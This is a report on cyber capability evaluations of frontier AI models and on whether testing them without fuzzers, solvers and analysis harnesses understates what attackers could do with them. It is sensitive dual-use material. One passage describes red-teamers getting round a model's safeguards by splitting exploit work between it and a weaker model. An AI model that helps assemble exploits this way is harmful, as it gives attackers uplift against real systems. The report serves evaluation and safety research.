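# Cyber capability evaluations and the uplift from pairing AI models with program-analysis tools

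## Capability evaluations and classical program-analysis tools

A cyber capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has abilities that would cause serious harm if an attacker used them, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software or breaking into a company's network. It is one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation; others cover threats such as biological weapons. The companies that build the models and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and how tightly to guard it.

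Software engineers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models could analyze code. These tools can scan a program's text for suspicious patterns, solve for inputs that reach a given line, or run the program on millions of random inputs. A language model can operate the tools or work from their output, and an attacker could set one up to do so. Published experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether testing a model without these tools understates what it could do with them.

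### What the tests look like

Many cyber evaluations use a cyber range, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a simulated network whose hosts and weaknesses form a chain of steps, starting with first access. Models are scored on how far along the chain they get. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range built by AISI, NIST found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model processes and generates.

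AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger defences and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title breached it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models are capable of, but not what a member of the public could get them to do.

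A range tests a whole attack, and finding new flaws in code may be a small part of that. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes a benchmark that tests flaw-finding more directly. It uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and a model may have to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had not, though most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

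All of these are stand-ins for what people fear, an attack on systems in daily use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety group, describes four steps evaluators take to get from a stand-in to the real risk. They choose a measure of risk, build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, bring out the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate to real use. The third step, called elicitation, includes the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that evaluators provide so that the score reflects the most the model can do. In this step the evaluators play the part of human attackers. According to Redwood Research, whether they have done enough depends on how their labour and skill compare with those of the attackers they represent.

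### What a score decides, and when a low one counts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks associated with a model that reaches the High capability threshold before deploying it. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, the policy also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

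In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early results, the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, that can mean a model that finds zero-days and builds working exploits for them in many well-defended critical systems, with no human help. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra reached the threshold, but it tightened its security controls and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet them.

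That puts a lot of weight on negative results, which are hard to establish. One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure might be bad luck. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue that current practice seldom yields rigorous evidence of inability, and they treat the question as a statistical test. Evaluators choose a success rate p₀ above which they would worry, run n independent trials and count the successes. If the true rate were p₀, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p₀)ⁿ. With p₀ at 1%, it takes 299 straight failures to bring that chance under 5%. Kimi K3 attempted The Last Ones ten times and completed it once. If it had failed all ten times, the same 5% standard would still not have ruled out a true success rate of almost 26%.

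Running more trials does not fix a poor set-up, though. All n runs share the same tools, prompts and budget, so the calculation bounds the success rate only under those conditions. A model may fail because a tool was missing or broken, or because it ran out of budget halfway. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a news report on AISI's tests of freely downloadable models, says the institute thinks its scores may slightly understate those models' abilities, since nobody had tuned them for the evaluations. The effect can be larger. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites work by the evaluator METR on certain agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, where changes in elicitation affected results much more than changes of model version did.

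Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, because elicitation methods and scaffolding (the software around a model) keep improving. These views are compatible if evaluators aim for an upper bound but usually get a lower bound. A low score is evidence of inability to the extent that the evaluators tried what a capable attacker would try. Capable attackers have access to program-analysis tools, many of them free.

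### The classical tools

Program-analysis tools were used in a public contest before language models were. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) credits the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held from 2014 to 2016, with pioneering fully autonomous systems that found, exploited and patched software flaws. The systems used fuzzing and symbolic execution, among other techniques. The target programs were simplified and ran on an artificial computer architecture. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge moved to real open-source software and introduced language models.

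Static analysis examines a program's code for possible flaws without running it. An analyser applies a set of rules to the code and produces a list of warnings, each with a location in the code. The simplest analysers match text patterns, such as calls to functions that have often caused flaws. Others first model how control and data move through the program, which lets them catch more complicated mistakes. Both kinds approximate what the program would do, and both flag some code that is fine and miss some real flaws. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) point out in *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* that an analyser covers only the weaknesses that its rules encode. False alarms lower an analyser's precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and misses lower its recall, the share of real flaws that it finds.

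The 47% to 80% miss rate cited for C code comes from a 2022 paper by Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* tested six analysers on 27 open-source projects with 192 known vulnerabilities. Both figures are for the same analyser, an anonymised commercial product that did better than the other five, and they differ because the paper used stricter and looser criteria for counting a vulnerability as found.

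| What counts as finding a flaw | Best single analyser misses | Best combination misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| Any warning in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| A warning of the right class in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| A warning of the right class in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

Combining analysers reduced the number of missed flaws but raised the share of functions with a warning by about 15 percentage points, in a body of code where only 223 of 55,203 functions (0.4%) contained any of the known flaws. The open-source tools in the study were released between 2018 and 2020, and newer ones may do better. However, the top row uses a lenient measure, because any warning in the right function counts as a find, even if it is about an unrelated problem.

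Newer releases do not look much better on a different test. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) took 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half of them vulnerable and half from after the fix, and checked whether three analysers, in versions up to 2026, gave more warnings for the vulnerable half. A randomly chosen vulnerable snapshot had more warnings than a randomly chosen fixed one between 49.5% and 52.6% of the time, with ties split evenly, where chance would give 50%. Later releases of one analyser, CodeQL, flagged more of the vulnerable snapshots but also more of the fixed ones, by nearly the same margin. Counting warnings is a blunt measure, because a fix may change a few lines and leave every unrelated warning in place, but the results suggest that an engineer can infer little from a warning alone. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey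 of 246 static security analysers, found a claim to have detected even one exploitable vulnerability for only 11.8% of them.

Taint analysis, usually a form of static analysis, traces whether untrusted data can reach a sensitive operation without passing a check. The user lists the sources, where outside data enters, and the sinks, which are sensitive operations such as a memory copy or a system command. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The tool marks the sources and sinks on a graph of the program, follows the data-flow links forward from each source, and reports the paths that reach a sink, up to a cap that keeps their number manageable. The lists are the weak point, because the tool doesn't report paths to a sink that nobody listed. It also raises a false alarm when it doesn't recognise a check that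 the data has passed.

Symbolic execution explores a program with unknowns in place of concrete inputs. At each branch, the tool follows both sides and records the condition for taking each, so every path has a list of conditions on the input. A constraint solver then looks for values that meet the whole list. This is usually an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as logic. It returns an example, shows that none exists, or runs out of time. Engineers can use this to find an input that brings the program to a chosen place or state. However, the number of paths can become unmanageable. Thirty independent yes-or-no branches in a row produce 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, and a loop whose length depends on the input can add more without limit. A common compromise is concolic execution, which runs the program on an ordinary input, collects the conditions along that one path, and solves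 for inputs that would branch off it.

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. It needs a fuzz driver (often called a fuzzing harness), a small program that feeds the inputs to the code under test, and it produces a collection of inputs that made the program fail. Most current fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and vary it further. Engineers often add sanitizers, run-time checks that stop the program at an illegal memory access even if it would otherwise have kept running. False alarms are rare because every report comes from an actual failure. However, random search almost never generates an input that meets a narrow condition, so fuzzing can miss flaws that only such inputs trigger. Fuzzing also depends on its oracle, the check that decides whether an observed behaviour is a flaw, and a fuzzer whose oracle detects only crashes won't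 report flaws that don't cause one.

*A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) tested five static analysers and 13 fuzzers on more than 100 known memory flaws in C and C++ programs. The fuzzers and the analysers found almost entirely different flaws, which is a reason to combine the two kinds of tool. Most of the flaws escaped every tool, which leaves room for a language model to contribute, though the study doesn't show that it would.

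### A toy example

Suppose a shop's website uses this function, which takes a voucher number and returns a price.

```
def price_after_voucher(v):   # v: a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295
    price = 20
    if 3 * v + 7 == 1000003:
        price = price - 25
    return price
```

The program calculates a price of minus 5 for exactly one voucher number, 333,332. It doesn't crash, and every line is valid code. The price is wrong only because it breaks an unwritten rule that prices should not fall below zero. A rule that a program should always obey is called an invariant.

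A static analyser with ordinary security rules reports nothing here. With an extra rule about negative prices, it can flag the subtraction. But an analyser that ignores the condition would give the same warning if the condition were `2 * v + 7 == 1000000`. That warning would be a false alarm, because the left side is always odd and the right side is even, so the condition can never be true.

The result of a taint analysis depends on what counts as a source reaching a sink. Suppose the source is a voucher number and the sink is the price a program returns. The voucher number only decides which branch runs, and no part of it ends up in the price. A tool will therefore find a path between them only if it follows branches as well as values.

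Symbolic execution does better. It treats `v` as an unknown and finds two paths, one ending in a price of 20 and the other in a price of minus 5. The solver then finds a value of `v` that leads to the second path, 333,332. For the odd-and-even version, it shows that no such value exists, which rules out the false alarm. Someone still has to specify the check for negative prices.

A purely random fuzzer has a one in 4,294,967,296 chance of guessing the right voucher number on each try. At 10,000 tries a second, it would need about five days on average. If voucher numbers were 64 bits long instead of 32, it would need about 58 million years. Unless the fuzz driver checked for negative prices, the fuzzer would discard even the right number, because the program would not crash.

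A language model can supply the missing rule by inferring from names like `price` and `voucher` that a negative result is wrong. It can then write the rule in a form that a solver or a fuzz driver can use. This equation is simple enough that current models would solve it unaided. The example shows how a model and a tool might divide the work, but experiments are needed to tell whether that division helps a strong model on a million lines of real code.

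The toy example also shows why no analyser can be perfect. A perfect analyser would always finish, report every real flaw and never raise a false alarm. If the function is altered to run any program P to the end before subtracting the 25, the price goes negative exactly if P stops. A perfect analyser could therefore determine whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this for every program. Every tool therefore falls short in some way. Fuzzers can miss flaws, symbolic execution may never finish, and most static analysers miss some flaws and raise some false alarms.

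### Three set-ups that pass for "the model alone"

In the simplest set-up, evaluators show the model code and grade its written answer. This tests how much the model can work out by reading alone. In the toy example, it could name the invariant and give the voucher number, but it could not run the function to check.

A second set-up adds a general command line, where the model can run programs, write scripts, see the output and try again. If the environment allows it, the model can install a fuzzer or a solver, or write a crude one. This set-up tests what the model achieves with whatever it chooses to run or build. A cyber range more or less requires a command line, since the model has to act on a network. A model reported to have done something "by itself" may therefore well have had one.

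The remaining set-up adds an analysis harness, software that connects the model to program-analysis tools and organises the work between them. Lekssays's codebadger is one example. It wraps an engine that turns a program into a code property graph, a single graph combining the program's syntax, its possible orders of execution and the dependencies between its parts. The model can request a taint trace or a program slice, which is the part of the code that can affect a chosen point. The harness translates the request into a query, runs it and returns the relevant lines. Lekssays built it this way because models often wrote invalid queries when they used such an engine directly. The paper's three case studies used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the current best models, so invalid queries may now be less common.

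Evaluations of a model with a harness measure uplift, the gain in results over a stated baseline. Using the same model with only a command line as the baseline measures what the harness adds, while using the same tools with no model measures what the model adds. An ablation, which removes one component and measures how much results drop, can then show how much that component contributed.

In practice, removing an agent's tools may not remove the capabilities they provide. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an experiment in which testers removed agents' dedicated command-line and Python tools on two sets of cybersecurity exercises. Performance fell only slightly because the agents found simple workarounds, although they used more tokens and one model struggled without its command line. If models can replace basic tools that easily, a strong model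 with a command line may already be able to assemble much of what a harness would provide, so adding the harness would produce little uplift. A study that compares a model using a harness with a text-only model can also overstate the uplift from the analysis tools, by crediting them with gains that a plain command line might have produced.

### The steps in finding a flaw

A tool that speeds up one part of the search may do nothing for the rest. One part is narrowing the code to a portion worth close attention. The toy program is too short to need this, but in the projects that Lipp and colleagues studied it meant finding a few hundred functions among 55,203. Static analysis, taint analysis and slicing can all help with this. Another part is stating the rule that the code should obey. The tools already include the rule for memory errors, but a person or a language model has to supply the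 one for the negative price.

Given a rule and a suspicious piece of code, someone must then determine whether the program can actually follow a path that breaks the rule. Symbolic execution and constraint solvers are used for this. Someone must also run the program, either to search for an input that makes it fail or to confirm that a suspected input does. That takes a fuzz driver, an oracle and often a fuzzer. The order of these steps can vary. For example, a fuzzer may find a crash in code that nobody had singled out, and someone must then explain which rule the code broke.

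## Which tools cyber evaluations give the model, and what safety frameworks ask for

In most published cyber tests, the testers do some of the steps of finding a flaw themselves, perhaps by supplying an input that makes the program fail, and then measure how well the model does the rest. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know which steps the testers did and which tools the model had. Developers publish a fair amount about the testers' steps but much less about the tools.

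### Where the tests start

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, describes four cyber tests. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic ran the tests with the model's safeguards off to find out what the underlying model could do.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The patch shows which lines the developers changed, so the model doesn't have to search millions of lines to find the flaw. Automatic checks award up to 16 flags for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

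Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags over 41 vulnerabilities when it made a single attempt of up to 300 turns. In a second set of runs, the software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early without a full exploit. The average rose about 7%, to 12.61, although the model received no new tools or information.

Anthropic used the standard harness that the benchmark's creators provide rather than one built for its own models. A harness is the scaffolding around the model, which may include program-analysis tools. A standard harness makes models easier to compare but may not bring out the most that any one of them can do.

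Another test, which Anthropic developed with Firefox's maker, Mozilla, gives the model crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in Firefox 147. The model has to work out which crashes are useful and build an exploit from one. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine running in an isolated container, without the sandbox that limits the damage a compromised page can do in the real browser.

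ExploitGym is a public benchmark of 869 known vulnerabilities in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each one, the model gets the source code, the build settings, an input that triggers the flaw, and a container to run the target in. Anthropic set time limits of two and six hours, and has dropped an older benchmark, CyberGym, which tested whether models could reproduce known vulnerabilities, because scores had come too close to the maximum.

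A tool for locating flaws would add little to these tests, since the testers have already located the flaw. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is different because the model has to find a vulnerability in a fully patched build, with no clues about where to look. The test is named after a Google project that continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software. The testers do give the model a fuzzing entry point, in effect a ready-made fuzz driver, so they have done one of the more laborious jobs in fuzzing. The test used about 830 entry points from 228 projects, all with known crashing inputs.

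Mythos 5.1 caused at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%, although the three models differed considerably in how far they could develop what they found. The models may be equally good at finding flaws, or something they had in common, such as the targets or the tools in the environment, may have held all three at about the same level. Repeating the test with different tools would help separate these explanations.

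The card does not list the analysis tools, if any, that the model had in these four tests, so readers can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 ran a fuzzer from the entry point it was given, wrote its own fuzzer, or mostly read the code.

OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's results on three test suites by Irregular. On the one that uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular ran the tests in sandboxes without public internet access, so Astra could use only the software already in them and whatever it wrote itself. OpenAI's summary doesn't identify the software already in the sandboxes.

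OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It withheld the product names, detailed configurations and exploit mechanics because some of the affected systems might still be unpatched. That is a good reason to withhold such details, but it seems a weaker one for not reporting whether a model had a static analyser or a solver, which would tell an attacker very little.

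*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearer public accounts of an agent's tools. The agents in this government exercise had a command line, Python and a text editor. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, provided the agents and one of the two sets of tasks.

| Test | What the model starts with | Published set-up |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (Anthropic's run) | A vulnerable build and its patch | Standard harness, 300 turns |
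| Firefox 147 | Known crashes in 50 categories | Container with Firefox's JavaScript engine |
| ExploitGym (Anthropic's run) | Source code, build settings and a triggering input | Container with the target, two or six hours |
| OSS-Fuzz (Anthropic's test) | A patched build and a fuzzing entry point | No tools listed |
| Irregular's suites (on Astra) | Varies; one suite uses real software and hardware | Sandbox without public internet, no tools listed |
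| Joint government exercise | Security puzzles | Command line, Python and text editor, 2.5 million tokens |

Most of these tests appear to use what the previous section called a model with a command line, and none is text-only. None of the published descriptions mentions a dedicated analysis harness, but such tools may have been either absent or installed and not mentioned.

### Taking the basic tools away

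In the government exercise, performance fell slightly when testers removed the agents' tools. Whether this is evidence that tools hardly matter depends on exactly what the testers removed.

AISI, the EU AI Office and Australian testers ran the cyber part on two open-source models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. They used capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to recover a hidden piece of text. They took 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from InterCode, and gave each agent ten attempts per task. They then varied one setting at a time, including the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the model's output and the available tools.

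When a tool was removed, the agent lost only its direct way of calling it. Python and Bash, the standard Linux command line, stayed installed in the container, and the instructions still listed the missing tool as available. Agents without the Python tool started Python from the command line, and agents without the command-line tools ran the same commands from inside a Python script. Model E also used its text editor about seven times as often when it didn't have the command-line tools.

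Model E's performance dropped most when it had no command line, while Model F did about equally well whichever tool was missing. Removing either tool had no significant effect in a statistical model fitted to all the variations.

On InterCode, removing the Python tool raised Model E's token use by 604 million and Model F's by 372 million, which Seah and colleagues report as 13-fold and 120-fold increases. Over 790 attempts, that averages roughly 765,000 and 470,000 extra tokens per attempt. The agents could usually stay within the limit of 2.5 million tokens despite the increase, but with a much tighter limit, removing the tool might have made many more attempts fail.

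Some of the scores were also so low that removing a tool couldn't lower them much. In one baseline, with all their tools, Model E succeeded in only about 10% of its Cybench attempts and Model F in about 8%.

But the same exercise also gives reason to doubt that an agent can replace every tool as easily as it replaced a command line. The testers had a language model scan the transcripts of the baseline InterCode runs for problems that were not the agent's fault. It flagged failed internet access in almost every one of the roughly 40 hard tasks, and in very few of the easy ones. It flagged missing applications about as often, usually in the same runs. The agents seem to have tried to use software that wasn't installed and then failed to download it. This doesn't prove that the missing software caused the failures, since an agent that is stuck will try more things and run into more errors.

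Calling Python from a command line takes a single command, but an agent that needs a constraint solver and has no internet connection would have to write one, and a crude solver may be much slower than a mature one. Today's best models are far stronger than Models E and F and would presumably manage more of this, but the exercise didn't test that. It also didn't test whether giving an agent a specialised analysis tool would raise its score. The testers suggested harsher future versions of the exercise, such as one with Python removed from the container.

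### What the frameworks and the law ask for

OpenAI describes its highest cyber threshold, Critical, in terms of a model that has tools. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra meets this threshold, which it had been unable to rule out a few weeks earlier. It added that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws at this level "with the right tools and access". A model also qualifies as Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

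Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tests were likewise meant to approximate the full capability that the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the AI model, using the best scaffolds available at the time. Read literally, this aim covers any analysis harness a capable attacker would build.

Anthropic uses two tiers for cyber capability. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still depends on people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run operations entirely by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, though it says the model is getting closer to Tier 2. Neither definition mentions tools, so evaluators must decide which tools the model should have when they judge its tier.

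The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers tools more directly. Companies that sign it should use state-of-the-art elicitation, and the chapter lists scaffolding and tools among the methods. At a minimum, the elicitation should match what realistic misusers could manage. It should also match how the developer expects people to use the model, including the tools the model will have.

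Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). California's SB-53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use of their models as well as public release. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

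Under a law like that, a vague commitment is easier to keep. Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores measure companies' written commitments as of 2025, so a company may do better or worse in practice. They also reflect the researchers' view that AI companies should meet the standards of much older industries.

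Developers have made serious attempts at elicitation, which in some respects go well beyond a basic test. OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert-led work on real, hardened products. Anthropic turned the safeguards off and tested the effect of telling its model to persevere. But the Code and OpenAI's framework both set the standard by what an attacker could do, and an outsider can't check whether a test meets that standard without knowing which tools the model had. Tests can also have other aims, as with Anthropic's choice of a standard harness for ExploitBench. Giving every model the same setup makes the comparison fairer, but some models may do better with a different one.

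It would help to know which results a decision depends on, because a missing tool matters less in a test that doesn't inform the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, lists the evaluations that inform the Critical judgement separately from "additional informational assessments".

### What an understated score would change

For Astra, it would probably have changed nothing. Expert testers saw the model find previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks, and a low benchmark score can't refute that evidence.

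Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.1 is more open to challenge, because it rests partly on the company having "yet to see novel offensive capability" from the model. If Mythos 5.1 could develop such capabilities with better tools, it might belong in Tier 2, and Anthropic uses the tiers to decide which protections it must build before a broad release. Although the company put the model in the lower tier, it left some margin for error by adding safeguards to the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, that block potentially harmful offensive uses.

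A developer can allow for imperfect elicitation with a safety margin, which means acting before the test score reaches the level that would cause concern. The margin has to be at least as large as the improvement an attacker could add later. In ExploitBench, a change as simple as telling the model to continue improved the result by about 7%. To set a margin for analysis tools, a developer would need to compare results with and without them, which none of Anthropic's four tests does.

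The improvement may also come after release. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding can make new protections necessary even if the model hasn't changed. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can respond by tightening its filters or watching for new patterns of misuse.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can do neither. Users can attach any tool, train the model further and remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies.

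This complicates estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually estimate the lag by comparing scores from the same or similar set-ups. If analysis tools help weaker models more, perhaps by replacing reasoning that a strong model can do unaided, the lag is shorter in practice than it looks. If only strong models can use the tools well, the lag is longer. Comparing models that have only basic tools can't show which is true.

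Weaker closed models matter for a similar reason. When Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyber risk, most Anthropic products pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no uplift over Opus 4.8. That may well be right, but it is reassuring only if Opus 4.8 is safe enough when someone pairs it with good tools.

Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic thinks favours defenders, but blocks the same work on compiled programs. Anthropic had already made that change for Claude Opus 5. So the question of what a model can find with an analyser or a fuzzer also applies to models the public can use today, with the safeguards on.

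### When benchmarks overstate the risk

A high score can overstate what an attacker could do in the real world. In several of the tests above, the model starts with a software flaw that someone else found. The Firefox test removes a layer of defence that a real attacker would have to get past. All of Anthropic's capability results come from a model without the safeguards that most users face.

A model may also have seen some of the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about this kind of contamination and built a new version from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, and it discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Memorised answers therefore can't explain all of Astra's lead.

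The evidence from well-defended targets is mixed. OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. But OpenAI's experts saw Astra break through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two groups used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". Astra is probably close to the level of ability needed to break into such targets, so a change in set-up could determine whether it succeeds.

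Benchmarks can also hide real progress, because a large difference between two models may not show when both score close to the maximum. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says this happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the April 2026 preview of Claude Mythos. The preview was much better at developing exploits, but the first benchmarks used to compare them were nearly saturated. ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed gaps of this kind.

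### What a model adds for an attacker who has the tools

Another objection is that, even if the scores are accurate, they may not show how much risk a new model adds, because attackers could already use fuzzers, analysers and older AI models. A new model's marginal risk is the harm its release makes possible beyond what attackers could already do. A model that finds a hundred flaws might add little marginal risk if a free fuzzer would have found nearly all of them.

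Suppose there are 100 vulnerable programs. An attacker with only analysis tools can find the flaws in 15 of them, a model without the tools can find the flaws in 20, and together they can find the flaws in 25. An evaluation that leaves out the tools would give a score of 20, which understates what the pair can do. That score also overstates the model's marginal contribution, because the model adds only 10 to the 15 the attacker could already find.

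Now suppose that the model and the tools work together much better and find 50. The model then adds 35, and the score of 20 understates both quantities. An evaluator needs results for both the tools alone and the combination to tell these cases apart.

For some tests, the first of these would be fairly easy to get. Anthropic could run an ordinary fuzzer on the same OSS-Fuzz entry points, for a similar time or cost, and count the crashes. The card gives no such count, so nobody can say how much of the 78.7% reflects the model's skill and how much a fuzzer could have done by itself. Crashes are also only the start of the grading scale. A fuzzer doesn't build exploits from the crashes it finds, so the results for exploit development are better evidence that the model adds something.

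The right baseline also depends on the attacker. A skilled team already knows how to set up a fuzzer and interpret its output, so its baseline should include what it can do with those tools without a model. Someone with little experience could download the same software and get almost nothing from it, so a model that can operate the tools may account for nearly all of that person's results. Free access to the tools therefore doesn't show that the marginal risk is small.

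OpenAI's threat modelling for Astra takes some account of this. The company considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, and asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack requires. Irregular's estimate that a success with Astra costs about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol is relevant, but it doesn't compare either model with the older tools.

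Anthropic rates jailbreaks, the techniques people use to get round a model's safeguards, on four criteria, including how far they take attackers beyond their current tools and capabilities. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for known vulnerabilities out of Fable 5.1 and never got a complete one from that model alone. In four sessions, it got a complete exploit by combining harmless-looking material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps.

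Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. Settling this would require a run in which the weaker model tried the same tasks alone, and the card reports none.

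## Narrowing a large codebase to the relevant code

Most of the tests in the previous section start the model at a known flaw, or at least at an entry point. Someone searching an unfamiliar project first has to work out where to look. GGML, a machine-learning library, has about 246,000 lines of code. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) measured files that averaged roughly 8 to 11 tokens per line, which would put GGML at two or three million tokens. Lekssays's estimate of hundreds of millions looks far too high, but even two or three million is a lot for a model to take in at once, and an operating system kernel can be 30 times as long.

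Performance also falls as projects grow. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models whole projects and a general description of one type of weakness, and asked which files contained it. It scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The average was 0.598 for projects smaller than 100 kilobytes and 0.058 for those above 10 megabytes. Part of that drop is due to chance, because a guess is more likely to be right when a project has few files.

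### What a map of the code returns

A call graph records which functions call which. An engineer or a model can query the graph for a function's callers, or for the functions it calls, to a chosen depth.

A program slice is more selective. To compute one, a tool starts from a single line and adds every statement that sets a value used there and every condition that decides whether the line runs. It repeats this for each added line until it finds nothing new. In the voucher example, a slice from the returned price would keep the whole function, since the condition and both assignments affect the result. If the function also wrote to a log, the slice would leave that out. Lekssays cites earlier work in which slicing removed up to 90% of the code.

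A query to a code property graph can combine syntax, control flow and data flow. For example, it could search for every memory copy whose length depends on outside input and return the locations. The results depend on the quality of the graph. Lekssays notes that mapping very large projects takes a lot of memory, and that the graph can't capture flaws that depend on timing.

Deciding whether a function is vulnerable often requires looking at code outside it. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the code of each of 138 vulnerable functions was enough on its own to reach the right verdict. Opus 4.8 judged that 99 of them (71.7%) required outside evidence, most often from a function that the vulnerable one called. The exact share depends on the accuracy of those judgments.

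### codebadger

Lekssays's codebadger, the harness described in the first section, can give a model taint traces and slices. It can also show the model where a value came from and which checks guard a line.

In one case study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used codebadger to audit GGML's 8,667 functions. Its queries found 54 places where the code allocates memory and more than 300 potentially dangerous operations, and it reported three main problems and 12 lesser ones. Lekssays does not say how many an attacker could exploit.

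In another case study, Lekssays told the model which file of the image library libtiff to examine and what type of flaw to look for. The model traced a value across several functions, found a missing check and confirmed the flaw by running the library. The maintainers had already fixed the flaw in a later version, but they did so after the model's training data ended. In the last case study, the model received a bug report about a different library, with an input that triggered the flaw, and wrote a correct patch on its first attempt.

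In two of the three studies, the model already had most of the information it needed to locate the relevant code. The studies show that a model can use codebadger's queries productively, but they don't measure uplift because none included a run without the tool. Sonnet 4.5 might have done as well with ordinary text search. Lekssays leaves large-scale testing for future work.

### The AISLE experiment

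In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and showcased several flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both open-source operating systems. Within two days, AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, published a reply by its founder, Stanislav Fort.

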